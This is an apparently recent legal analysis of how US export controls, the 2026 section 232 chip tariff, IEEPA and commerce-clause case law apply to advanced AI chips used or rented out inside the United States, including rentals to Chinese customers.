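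| A seller ships the chips from Taiwan, knowing about the rental | Reexport; license required | Import; no export license required |
| The provider already has the chips and begins the rental | Transfer (in-country); license required | No event under the EAR |
| The customer logs in and trains its model | Not an export | Not an export |
| The provider learns that the customer works for Chinese military intelligence | License required for the transfer, and for US persons who help | License required for US persons who help |

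The provider would also supply software, such as the tools that divide a training job among thousands of chips. According to Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS has historically not treated remote use of software on a US server as an export, provided the use meets the conditions in its advisory opinions. The provider can meet those conditions by keeping its tools on its own machines.

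The customer will want to take the trained model home, and sending the file from Virginia to Shenzhen is an export. In January 2025, BIS created a control list entry, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced models, but Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule removed it. An ordinary commercial customer would therefore generally need no license to download its model. If the customer is on the Entity List, the computing service would still not be an export, but the listing's restrictions would apply to software, technical files and probably the model itself.

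The news site The Information reported in 2024 that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was renting advanced Nvidia chips in the United States from the American cloud company Oracle. ByteDance could not have bought the same chips for a data center in China without a license.

US sites are easier to police, which is a practical reason to treat them more leniently. Investigators can visit a building in Virginia without asking another government, a court can order the provider to hand over its records, and the chips are harder to divert than in a country with weak export controls. These advantages help with smuggling and false statements, but BIS's concern in Johor is the computing power itself, and a model that a Chinese company trains in Virginia is as capable as one it trains in Malaysia.

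The November 2026 rule may even make Virginia more attractive. A Shenzhen company whose Malaysian provider has no license by 17 February 2027 could move its training to the United States. The distance would matter little, because the chips mostly exchange data with one another and a delay of a fraction of a second in the customer's commands is harmless. But an American provider may turn the customer away for fear of a later ban, and the customer may not want its data within reach of US courts.

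### Releasing technology to foreign nationals

Export law has long covered the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, even when the release takes place entirely inside the United States. BIS treats this release, called a deemed export, as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

If an engineer at a chip company in California shows the unpublished layout of a new processor to a colleague from China who is on a work visa, the company has made an export to China, even though both engineers are in the same office. There is no export if the colleague has a green card or refugee status, because BIS does not count permanent residents and refugees as foreign persons. If the colleague left China and later became a Canadian citizen, the export is to Canada.

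Some releases do not require a license. When BIS introduced its China controls on advanced chips in October 2022, it excluded deemed exports from the new license requirement. Chip companies still need licenses for some of their engineers, because older national security controls cover much of the technology for designing and manufacturing processors. Published information is outside the EAR, so a Chinese student in Texas can learn to program an H100 from Nvidia's public manuals.

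The deemed export rule does not help BIS with the Shenzhen customer because it controls knowledge, and a person can train a model on a rented chip for years without learning how to design or make one. The rule would also apply to the layout of a processor that nobody had built yet.

### Work by US persons for listed end uses

Section 744.6 uses ECRA's authority to regulate the activities of US persons. It requires them to get a license before supporting nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, or the military intelligence services of China and several other countries. Support includes performing any contract or service that the person knows may assist one of these end uses or users. The requirement applies wherever the person does the work, even if no item involved is subject to the EAR.

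Under section 744.6, a US person is a US citizen, a permanent resident, a company organized under US law, or anyone physically in the United States. A Chinese engineer on a short visit to Virginia is therefore a US person under that section, even though the deemed export rules treat the same engineer as a foreign person.

If the Virginia provider knows that a customer belongs to the intelligence arm of China's armed forces, the provider needs a license to rent that customer 100 H100s. Those chips total 1,583,200 TPP, well under the threshold in section 744.24, but section 744.6 has no minimum. The provider's engineers also need authorization for their part of the work. The rule would be the same if the data center used processors with no connection to US technology.

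In principle, the military intelligence control in section 744.6 reaches further into the United States than anything else in the EAR. It rarely applies to a commercial rental, though, because the provider has to know about the end use, and BIS's definition of a military intelligence user covers intelligence and reconnaissance organizations, not a country's armed forces as a whole. A Chinese shipbuilder with navy contracts would often fall outside that definition. Congress widened the statute in December 2022 to include foreign military and security services more generally, and BIS proposed in July 2024 to extend section 744.6 to match, but the narrower definition was still in the regulations in early 2025.

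Section 744.6 also restricts help for advanced chip factories in China. An engineer in Arizona may need a license to diagnose a faulty etching machine at a plant in Wuhan over a video call, even if the machine is Japanese.

### Chips with an unlawful past or future

General Prohibition 10, which bars people from dealing with an item they know to be connected with a violation, also applies in the United States. Suppose a dealer in Texas sells 2,000 H100s to a buyer in California. The sale is not an export or a transfer (in-country), and trucking the chips to Los Angeles requires no license. But if the dealer knows that the buyer will ship them to Shenzhen without a license, the sale is illegal. A warehouse that stores the chips or a bank that finances the purchase also breaks the law if it knows of the plan. The federal smuggling statute also bans buying, selling or concealing goods before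 an export that the person knows to be illegal.

Prosecutors have used these laws against people who handled AI chips inside the country. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 processors. According to the department, others in the network replaced the Nvidia labels on chips in US warehouses with labels naming a fake company.

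In these cases the offense is preparing an export. General Prohibition 10 can also restrict a chip's domestic use because of something in its past. If a smuggler sends an H100 to Hong Kong and a broker later sells it back to a company in Ohio, the company violates the prohibition by running the chip with knowledge of that history. The company can run an identical H100 that came through lawful channels. Of all the controls in the EAR, this one comes closest to following a chip into an American data center because of the chip's history.

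BIS's guidance on Huawei's Ascend processors would have a similar effect. If a company imported Ascend servers to Ohio, the servers would be subject to the EAR, but BIS would still have to prove the earlier violation, which requires that the chips were subject to the EAR while they were still in China. Few American companies are likely to risk an enforcement case over whether BIS could prove it.

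General Prohibition 10 does not cover the Virginia rental, because renting a chip to a restricted company does not create an export violation where there was none before.

### The proposal to identify foreign cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers of infrastructure as a service verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. Providers and their foreign resellers would have collected names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and certified their procedures to the department every year. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The department could have restricted accounts linked to particular countries or persons.

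The proposal rested on two executive orders rather than ECRA. President Trump ordered the identity checks in Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), and President Biden added the reports on AI training in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025. He revoked Biden's order on his first day, removing the main basis for the training reports, but left his own in place. Commerce is not known to have issued a final rule since.

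Under the November 2026 rule, a distributor has to ask a data center in Warsaw about its customers and their owners, but doesn't have to ask one in Virginia. The Virginia provider decides for itself how much to ask its customers, though it still has to check the Treasury Department's sanctions lists. Cremean describes sanctions as a separate system focused on the parties to a transaction. A Treasury ban on dealing with a company would normally cover renting it a computer.

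The president's powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) do not depend on an export. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the president can regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign national has an interest. A Shenzhen company's contract to rent 5,000 chips in Virginia could well qualify. The president might be able to restrict such rentals without new legislation, though a court could ask whether the declared emergency covers them.

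### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered a more direct solution. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, H.R. 2683, would add a third power to section 4812, over foreign persons' remote access to items subject to US jurisdiction. The definition of remote access has several parts:

- The access takes place "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Carelessness is enough for civil liability, but the bill does not lower the standard of proof for crimes, which under ECRA require willful conduct.
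- The item is "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". This includes every chip in Virginia.
- The user is "a foreign person" who connects "through a network connection". The internet and cloud computing services are named as examples.
- The user connects "from a location other than where the item is physically located".
- The Secretary of Commerce determines that using the item "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy.

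Under this definition, the chip can be inside the United States, because the user and the chip only have to be in different places. An engineer in Shenzhen who logs in to a server in Virginia fits the wording. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) also describes the bill as covering remote access to "sensitive US-based technologies".

The *Remote Access Security Act* that the U.S. House of Representatives passed in September 2024 applied to controlled items "without regard to the physical location of the item". The 2026 version omits these words, so a provider in Virginia could argue that the House narrowed the bill on purpose. The phrase probably disappeared in a general rewrite, since the House also removed the bill's restriction to items on the Commerce Control List and its list of example risks, which included AI models that could help design weapons or evade human control.

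Another amendment in the 2026 bill supports the same reading. ECRA's penalties provision currently refers to an in-country transfer "outside the United States". The House would add remote access, and providing remote access, to that provision without repeating those words. The drafters could have reused the phrase to exclude chips in the United States, so its absence suggests that they did not intend to.

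The bill would not fully match the November 2026 rule, because the bill depends on who the user is, while section 744.24 depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The table applies the bill's wording to H100s in Virginia, assuming the Secretary has found the use risky enough.

| User | Remote access under the bill? |
|---|---|
| An engineer in Shenzhen working for a Shenzhen company | Yes |
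| A US citizen in California working for the Shenzhen company's Delaware subsidiary | Probably not, because the user and the subsidiary are both US persons |
| The subsidiary's colleagues in Shenzhen, through its account | Yes |
| A Norwegian company's staff in Oslo | Yes, though Norway is a US ally |
| A Chinese student on a visa, from a dormitory in Ohio | Probably, if the deemed export meaning of "foreign person" applies |
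| The same student, at a keyboard in the data center | No, because the student is in the same place as the chip |

BIS could exempt the Norwegian company and most students by regulation. The Delaware subsidiary is harder to deal with, because BIS cannot use a power over foreign persons against a US company whose American staff do the work.

The bill leaves most of these choices to BIS. It contains no TPP threshold, but BIS could, for example, apply the 12,000,000 threshold to data centers in the United States. The Secretary would have to decide which uses carry a serious risk before any license requirement applied, although Bloomberg Government describes the bill as prohibiting remote access to controlled items without a license. BIS would have to keep two congressional committees informed about the risk, method and economic effects of any such rule, but would not need their approval. An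 earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access and Security Act* (2025), included a second branch for "any other form of access specified in regulations", which the House left out of the version it passed.

The power would also extend well beyond AI chips. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* mentions software as a service alongside rented infrastructure, and says BIS could take enforcement action against US and foreign parties. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects significant disruption for cloud companies, which have built their compliance systems over nearly twenty years on the understanding that computing power is not an export.

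The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It then went to the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview*. Wise names Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons as the sponsors and cosponsors of a Senate version, S. 3519. In June the bill's House sponsor, Lawler, offered the same text as an addition to a larger bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

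Neither attempt had produced a law by 18 November 2026, when WilmerHale described the bill as still pending in an outgoing Congress. That Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Unless both houses pass the bill and the president signs it, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

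## Import rules that follow chips into domestic use, and the constitutional limits

Import law gives the government more control over chips inside the United States than export law does. Most AI chips pass through US customs before anyone in the country can use them, and Congress has given the president broad power to set the terms on which goods enter. Since January 2026, the duty on some AI chips has depended on how the buyer will use them.

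### The 25 percent tariff on certain AI chips

President Trump imposed this tariff in Proclamation 11002 of 14 January 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). He relied on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department had found that the United States fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it requires.

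The tariff applies to computers and parts under three subheadings of the tariff schedule, and only if they are or contain a chip in one of two narrow bands. The annex in the Federal Register (2026) defines the bands by TPP and by memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory:

- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with a bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second; or
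- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with a bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia's H200 falls into the first band and AMD's MI325X into the second. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200 but slower memory, so it falls in neither. The newer B200 is too powerful for either.

Chips within the bands pay 25 percent unless the importer claims one of seven domestic uses, each with its own tariff heading.

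| Heading | Exempt use in the United States | Conditions in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| 9903.79.03 | Data centers | More than 100 megawatts of new load for AI training, inference, simulation or synthetic data |
| 9903.79.04 | Repairs or replacements | The work takes place in the United States |
| 9903.79.05 | Research and development | Systematic study, or systematic use of knowledge to make or improve products |
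| 9903.79.06 | Startups | The user is an "emerging growth company" under securities law |
| 9903.79.07 | Consumer electronics outside data centers | Examples are gaming, personal computers, workstations and cars |
| 9903.79.08 | Civil industry outside data centers | Examples are factory robots and industrial machinery |
| 9903.79.09 | Public sector | No definition |

The Secretary of Commerce can add other uses that strengthen the US technology supply chain or domestic manufacturing.

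An exemption's definition can be broader or narrower than its name suggests. An emerging growth company can have annual revenue of more than a billion dollars, so the startup exemption covers some large cloud companies. The data center exemption leaves out small sites. Suppose a private hospital in Ohio buys 64 H200s at $30,000 each to read scans in its own server room. The room needs far less power than the data center exemption's 100-megawatt threshold, routine diagnosis is not research, and the hospital is neither a factory nor a government body. Unless the hospital counts as a startup, no exemption clearly applies, and the importer may owe $480,000 in tariffs.

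None of the headings depends on who benefits from the computing power. A data center in Virginia that meets the 100-megawatt test can import H200s duty-free and rent all of them to a company in Shenzhen.

### How importers claim an exempt use

In the proclamation, President Trump left it to the Secretary of Commerce to decide whether end-use certifications were necessary. The Secretary must publish any resulting changes in the Federal Register. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *GUIDANCE* (2026) instructs importers to enter the heading for the exempt use, and the additional duty is then zero. It lists and defines the exempt uses but does not prescribe a form or supporting documents.

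The law firm White & Case points out this gap in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* and contrasts it with tariff provisions that require proof of actual end use. Customs brokers, who file entries for importers, have partly filled the gap. The broker Deringer, for example, has importers sign its own *Semiconductor Articles Declaration* (2026) to acknowledge their responsibilities. The form protects the broker and creates a record, but it is not a government certificate.

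An importer who claims an exemption should therefore keep evidence that the claimed use was real when the chips entered. For a data center, this could be the purchase order, the power contract showing the new load, and the delivery record. The importer remains responsible if it had reason to doubt a customer's false account.

### If the use changes after import

The proclamation has no equivalent of the change-of-use clause in the November 2026 rule. Suppose a company imports 1,000 H200s at $30,000 each for a 150-megawatt data center in Ohio and is exempt from the $7.5 million duty. Eight months later, it moves 200 of them to a 20-megawatt site that meets none of the exemptions. The duty on those chips would have been $1.5 million, but the proclamation doesn't require the company to report the move or pay the duty.

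Ordinary customs law might fill the gap. The tariff schedule has a general rule for goods whose classification depends on their actual use in the United States. The importer must intend that use at import, the goods must then be used that way, and the importer must submit proof within three years of entry. The headings' wording, "for use in U.S. data centers", resembles the wording of provisions that fall under this rule. If Customs applies the rule, a chip that never reaches the Ohio data center loses its exemption. It is unclear how long the chip must stay there, and eight months of real use may well be enough. Customs did not mention the rule in its January message.

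Under section 592 of the Tariff Act of 1930, however, Customs can penalize an importer for a material false statement, even a negligent one, and recover the unpaid duty. The company made such a statement if it planned the move to the smaller site before the chips arrived, but not if it honestly changed its plans afterward.

The duty also does not pass to later owners. If the Ohio company sells its H200s to a broker in Texas, Customs can pursue the importer over its original claim, but the broker owes no duty if it uses the chips differently. Under the stricter EAR, by contrast, later owners abroad may need a new license.

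### Why chips for China pass through the United States

The tariff makes most sense alongside the rule on sales to China that BIS published a day later. According to the Federal Register, the rule allows case-by-case review only for exports from the United States of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An H200 shipped directly from Taiwan to Shanghai is not an export from the United States, so BIS still presumes that it should refuse a license.

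The laboratory that tests the chips before export must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale. It can test a representative sample from each batch. BIS requires the tests to take place "in the customs territory of the United States". That territory excludes foreign trade zones, where companies can store and test goods and then send them abroad without paying duty.

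Customs normally refunds most of the import duty on goods that are later exported, under a procedure called drawback. Proclamation 11002 rules out drawback, so the importer of an H200 that enters from Taiwan for testing and continues to Shanghai cannot recover the 25 percent duty.

The two sets of limits do not match exactly. The table uses the manufacturers' published memory speeds and assumes the exporter meets BIS's other conditions.

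| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Tariff if bound for China | Case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | None | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 25% | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | 25% | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | None | No |

The January rule also has conditions that apply inside China. If the chips are for a cloud provider, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users who are located in, or have parent companies in, China, Russia or six other countries. The provider may not pass on the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone the exporter has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees. The rule also caps total shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the number that US customers have received for domestic use.

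According to the Associated Press, in Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), BIS had approved licenses for 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs for companies with Chinese ties by 11 May 2026, though approval does not mean the chips were sold. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and that it announced in November that it had stopped shipping them. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

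### A duty on imports or a tax on exports

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to China if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State", and ECRA separately bars BIS from charging a fee for license applications. Members of Congress had already cited the constitutional ban in a letter about an earlier arrangement for weaker chips, published by the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez (2025). A charge on import avoids both prohibitions, at least in form. Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren demands Nvidia CEO testify* reports that the government would route the chips through the United States so it could treat its share as an import tariff.

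The Congressional Research Service takes the same view of the purpose in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* and describes the proclamation as implementing the 25 percent fee. The law firm WSGR calls the tariff a way for the government to get a share of permitted sales.

Courts look past labels in this area. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports that the government had defended as a user fee. An exporter could argue that the chip tariff falls mainly on chips bound for China, because it exempts nearly every domestic use and gives no refund on export. The government would answer that the duty is due when the chip arrives, whether or not it leaves again, and that the Ohio hospital would owe it too. That answer becomes weaker as the Secretary exempts more domestic uses like the hospital's.

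Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal have raised a statutory objection. They argue that section 232 is meant for imports that threaten national security and that using it for chip exports could contradict its purpose, according to UA.News' *US Democrats investigate Nvidia H200 chip sales to China*, which relays a report by The Hill. No court has ruled on either objection. Nvidia has the clearest financial reason to sue, but it depends on BIS for its licenses.

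### Changes to the tariff since January 2026

The Secretary of Commerce had until 1 July 2026 to report on the market for data center chips, so that the president could decide whether to modify the tariff. According to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan 2026), the report had not appeared by 27 August. Stan cites an estimate from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include large technology companies, that ending the data center exemption would cost the US economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs.

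*Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) credits the exemption with letting in $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 without meaningful payment of the duty. This probably overstates the exemption's effect, because servers with B200s or B300s fall outside the two bands and would have entered free of this duty anyway. Large sums would be due only if the president widened the bands as well as ending the exemption.

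He may do so. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration was drafting a "targeted" chip tariff under which companies that produce in the United States would pay nothing, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). The tariff would depend on the manufacturer's investments, not on what the buyer does with the chip. The administration had still not announced it, according to a Reuters report of 26 November in The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*.

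The day before, the US Trade Representative proposed new tariffs on goods from 14 economies. The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) describes them as replacing emergency tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down. Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't* reports that chips and servers would be exempt unless they come from China.

### Technology from foreign adversaries

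The tariff affects what a domestic use costs. A second set of import-side rules lets the government prohibit the use itself. Under Executive Order 13873 of May 2019, the Commerce Department can block "any acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in, or use of" information and communications technology if three conditions are met:

- A company that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over designed, developed, manufactured or supplied the technology.
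- A foreign country or foreign national has an interest in it, which can be an interest in a contract to provide it.
- The transaction poses an undue risk to US infrastructure or the digital economy, or an unacceptable risk to national security.

BIS administers the detailed regulations in 15 CFR part 791, which list China and Russia among the foreign adversaries. BIS has a power over domestic use here that it lacks under the EAR, because the order rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which expressly mentions "use".

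If a company in Ohio installed Huawei's Ascend servers, BIS could use part 791 to prohibit it from running them, without proving an earlier export violation. BIS would have to show the risk and a continuing foreign interest, which is easy if Huawei supplies updates or repairs and harder if the company bought the servers outright and maintains them itself. Importing an H100 does not by itself bring it under part 791, because neither Nvidia nor TSMC is a company from a foreign adversary. But the wording could cover an H100 supplied by a reseller in Hong Kong, since Hong Kong counts as part of China. Renting the chip to a customer in Shenzhen does not bring it under the rule, because the customer receives the technology rather than supplying it.

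BIS has used this power sparingly. In June 2024 it prohibited the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States and, from the end of September, from updating it. BIS told existing users that they would face no penalties for keeping the software, though without updates it would soon protect them poorly. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule on internet-connected cars that bans certain Chinese and Russian software from model year 2027 and hardware from model year 2030. The rule also stops manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control from selling new connected cars in the United States, even cars built in American factories. Drivers can keep using the cars they already have.

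In both cases BIS restricted sellers but not ordinary users, although the regulations would have allowed it to go further. Stan also mentions a draft ban on Chinese equipment in data centers. A ban on installing or running such equipment would be closer to a control on domestic computing, but it would depend on the link to China, and most American data centers could comply without changing their AI chips.

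### Federal purchases from December 2027

Congress has also barred federal agencies, starting on 23 December 2027, from buying electronic products or services that include chips from three Chinese manufacturers: SMIC, which makes processors for other companies, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The ban is in Section 5949 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023, which lets the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce add companies with ties to the governments of China and certain other countries.

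The ban applies even to a chip deep inside a product. An agency cannot buy a server with eight American-designed B200s if its power supply contains a controller from SMIC. A private bank can still buy and run the same server, and an agency that installed one before the deadline can keep using it, because Congress did not require agencies to remove existing equipment. A supplier may reasonably rely on its own suppliers' certifications, so it does not have to open every component.

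An earlier procurement law on Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment reaches further into private conduct than section 5949, which by its wording covers only what a supplier sells to the government. Since August 2020, section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 has generally barred agencies from contracting with a company that uses such equipment as an essential part of its systems, even in work unrelated to the contract. Congress could use the same approach to discourage certain uses of AI chips without prohibiting them, by refusing contracts to data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to restricted companies. Such a law would rest on the government's freedom to choose its suppliers, and a provider with no federal customers could ignore it.

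### Guns that once crossed a state line

Congress could also regulate use directly. It needs a constitutional power to do so, usually the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the states. The closest precedent for a rule that follows an object because of its past travel is in gun law.

*Scarborough v. United States* (1977) arose after police found four guns in the bedroom of a Virginia man with a felony conviction. Federal law made it a crime for a felon to possess a gun "in commerce or affecting commerce". Prosecutors showed that the guns had come from outside Virginia, but not when. Scarborough argued that he had acquired them before his conviction and that their travel had ended by the time he became a felon. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction 7–1. It required only a "minimal nexus", meaning that the gun had at some time been in interstate commerce.

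The Court was interpreting a statute in that case and did not analyze whether the Constitution allows Congress to rely on such a slight connection, although lower courts have generally read the decision as settling that too. Prosecutors still use the same test under the current ban on gun possession by felons, usually by calling an expert to testify that the gun was made in another state.

The Court took a stricter line in *United States v. Lopez* (1995). A student had carried a handgun into a San Antonio high school, and a federal law banned guns near schools. The Court held, five to four, that the law exceeded Congress's power. It said Congress can regulate three things under the commerce power: the channels of interstate commerce; its instrumentalities and the people or things in it; and activities that substantially affect it. Carrying a gun near a school was not an economic activity,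 and the law did not require a link between the particular gun and commerce. Congress responded in 1996 by limiting the law to guns that have moved in, or otherwise affect, interstate or foreign commerce. Appeals courts have upheld the amended version.

In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court took a broader view of Congress's power. Two California women grew or obtained marijuana for their own medical use, as state law permitted, and none of it had to cross a state line. The Court held, six to three, that Congress could prohibit this because home-grown marijuana, taken as a whole, could undermine federal control of the national market. Under *Raich*, Congress does not need to show that a particular item ever crossed a state line.

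Several judges doubt that *Scarborough* can be reconciled with *Lopez*. In *United States v. Patton* (2006), a federal appeals court found that a ban on body armor for violent felons fit none of the three *Lopez* categories, and upheld it only because the court was bound by *Scarborough*. When the Supreme Court declined to review a similar case in 2011, *Alderman v. United States*, Justice Thomas objected in an opinion that Justice Scalia joined almost in full. Thomas warned that, on the lower court's reading, Congress could ban possession of anything that had ever crossed a state line. In 2022 Judge James Ho of the Fifth Circuit made a similar argument in the case of a man convicted over two shotgun shells he had found in a dumpster. The Supreme Court has not overruled *Scarborough*, and lower courts continue to follow it.

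### A statute on chips that once crossed a border

Suppose Congress made it a crime to operate, without a license, any covered chip that "has moved in interstate or foreign commerce". An H100 from Taiwan in a Texas data center would clearly meet that test under *Scarborough*. Without that precedent, how much of the law was constitutional would depend on how the chips were used.

| Use in the United States | With *Scarborough* | If the Supreme Court overruled it |
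|---|---|---|
| A Virginia company rents 5,000 H100s to a customer in Shenzhen | Valid | Valid, because the rental is itself foreign commerce |
| An Ohio company rents 5,000 H100s to a customer in Ohio | Valid | Very probably valid, because renting computing power is an economic activity with effects on a national market |
| A large bank runs 200 H100s for its own staff | Valid | Probably valid for the same reason |
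| A hobbyist runs one used H100 at home for no payment | Valid | Doubtful, unless the ban is an essential part of a wider scheme as in *Raich* |

A chip's past travel would therefore decide only the least important cases. AI computing is a business, so Congress could regulate most of it even if every chip had been made in the building where it runs. This makes chips much easier for Congress to regulate than guns near schools.

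The border-crossing clause could narrow the statute. A chip that one company designs, fabricates, packages and uses in Arizona might never move in interstate commerce as a finished product. In *United States v. Mosby* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted that ammunition assembled in one state had the necessary link to interstate commerce because its components had come from elsewhere. On that reasoning, the statute would cover the Arizona chip if its memory was imported.

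Owners who bought their chips before such a law might claim that the government had taken their property without the compensation the Constitution requires. That claim would be difficult under *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), in which the Supreme Court allowed Congress to ban the sale of eagle feathers that traders had lawfully acquired before the birds became protected, partly because the traders could still keep or display them. A law that made a $30,000 chip unusable for any purpose would be more vulnerable than one that only excluded certain customers. If a law restricted chips because of the content people produced with them, courts would also have to consider freedom of speech.

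### What the president or an agency can do without Congress

BIS cannot necessarily make a rule on its own just because Congress could pass it as a law. To require a license for ordinary domestic use, BIS would have to rely on ECRA's general clause about other necessary actions.

Courts are wary when an agency relies on such clauses for a major power. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. The Supreme Court named the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) and used it in 2023 to strike down President Biden's cancellation of student loans. Imports of processing units totaled $143.2 billion in six months, which suggests how large a domestic licensing system for AI chips would be.

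President Trump had imposed tariffs on most imports under IEEPA, which lets the president "regulate" the importation of property. On 20 February 2026, the Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that this does not include the power to impose tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*, 2026).

The justices in the majority reached that result for different reasons. TechNews' *Supreme Court overturns Trump IEEPA tariffs* lists Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett as the three who supported the part of the ruling on the major questions doctrine. According to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026), Roberts rejected the argument that the doctrine does not apply to emergency powers or foreign affairs. Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson joined him only on the wording of the statute, which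 they considered sufficient without the doctrine. Roberts's view on emergencies and foreign affairs therefore had three votes and does not bind lower courts. In *Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs with Justices Split on Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), the law firm Venable still expects the decision to influence how those courts treat claims of agency power.

A BIS rule on purely domestic use would face two legal problems. It would be a major step without clear authorization from Congress, and it would conflict with the word "foreign" in ECRA's definition of an in-country transfer. The dissenters' arguments would do little to help BIS. Justice Kavanaugh argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, but requiring a license for an Ohio bank that serves Ohio customers has little to do with foreign affairs.

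BIS can also expect less deference from courts than it once could. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told courts to interpret statutes themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. The Court based this on the Administrative Procedure Act, from which Congress largely exempted BIS's export work, so the government could argue that courts should still defer to BIS on export controls. That argument would be hard to win after *Learning Resources*, in which six justices interpreted an emergency statute themselves and ruled against the president.

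An IEEPA order that stopped American companies from renting chips to customers in Shenzhen would have a stronger legal basis than the tariffs did. The customer's rental contract can supply the foreign interest in property that IEEPA requires. The statute expressly allows the president to prohibit the use of such property, while upholding the tariffs would have required the Court to find a taxing power that the statute does not mention. Without a foreign interest, IEEPA does not apply, so the president could not use it to stop an American company from running its own H100s for American customers, even though the chips came from Taiwan.

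The president might try to attach conditions to imports under section 232 instead, for example by admitting chips only if the importer promises not to supply restricted companies. The Supreme Court read section 232 broadly in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), when it allowed President Ford to charge license fees on imported oil. But it added that the section does not authorize every action that has a remote effect on imports. A condition that the importer accepts at the port for a particular shipment has a reasonable chance under that standard. A rule for H100s that entered years earlier without conditions would not adjust imports.

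## Provenance rules for other goods and in other countries

The United States attached conditions to the foreign use of its exports long before AI chips existed. Nuclear fuel and weapons parts stay under US rules after they reach the buyer. In 2025, China and Malaysia introduced their own origin rules. The table compares four of these systems.

| System | What marks the item | When the mark ends | Mixing with unmarked items | Who enforces it abroad |
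|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-supplied nuclear material | Transfer under a cooperation agreement, or production with transferred items | When the item leaves the partner's territory or becomes unusable | The mark covers a proportional share | The partner's own authorities and international inspectors |
| US arms parts | An entry on the Munitions List | No end date | The whole product needs US approval | The State Department |
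| China's Notice 61 on rare earths (suspended) | Chinese rare earths or Chinese technology | No end date | The mark applies from 0.1 percent of value | China's Ministry of Commerce |
| Malaysia's AI chip permit | US origin | When the chip has left Malaysia | No rule | Nobody, since it applies only in Malaysia |

### Nuclear material in foreign power plants

Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires the government to have a cooperation agreement with a foreign partner before American companies can supply that partner with reactors or large amounts of nuclear material. In *Message to the Congress Transmitting the EURATOM-United States Nuclear Energy Cooperation Agreement*, Clinton (1995) submitted such an agreement with the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), to which all European Union countries belong.

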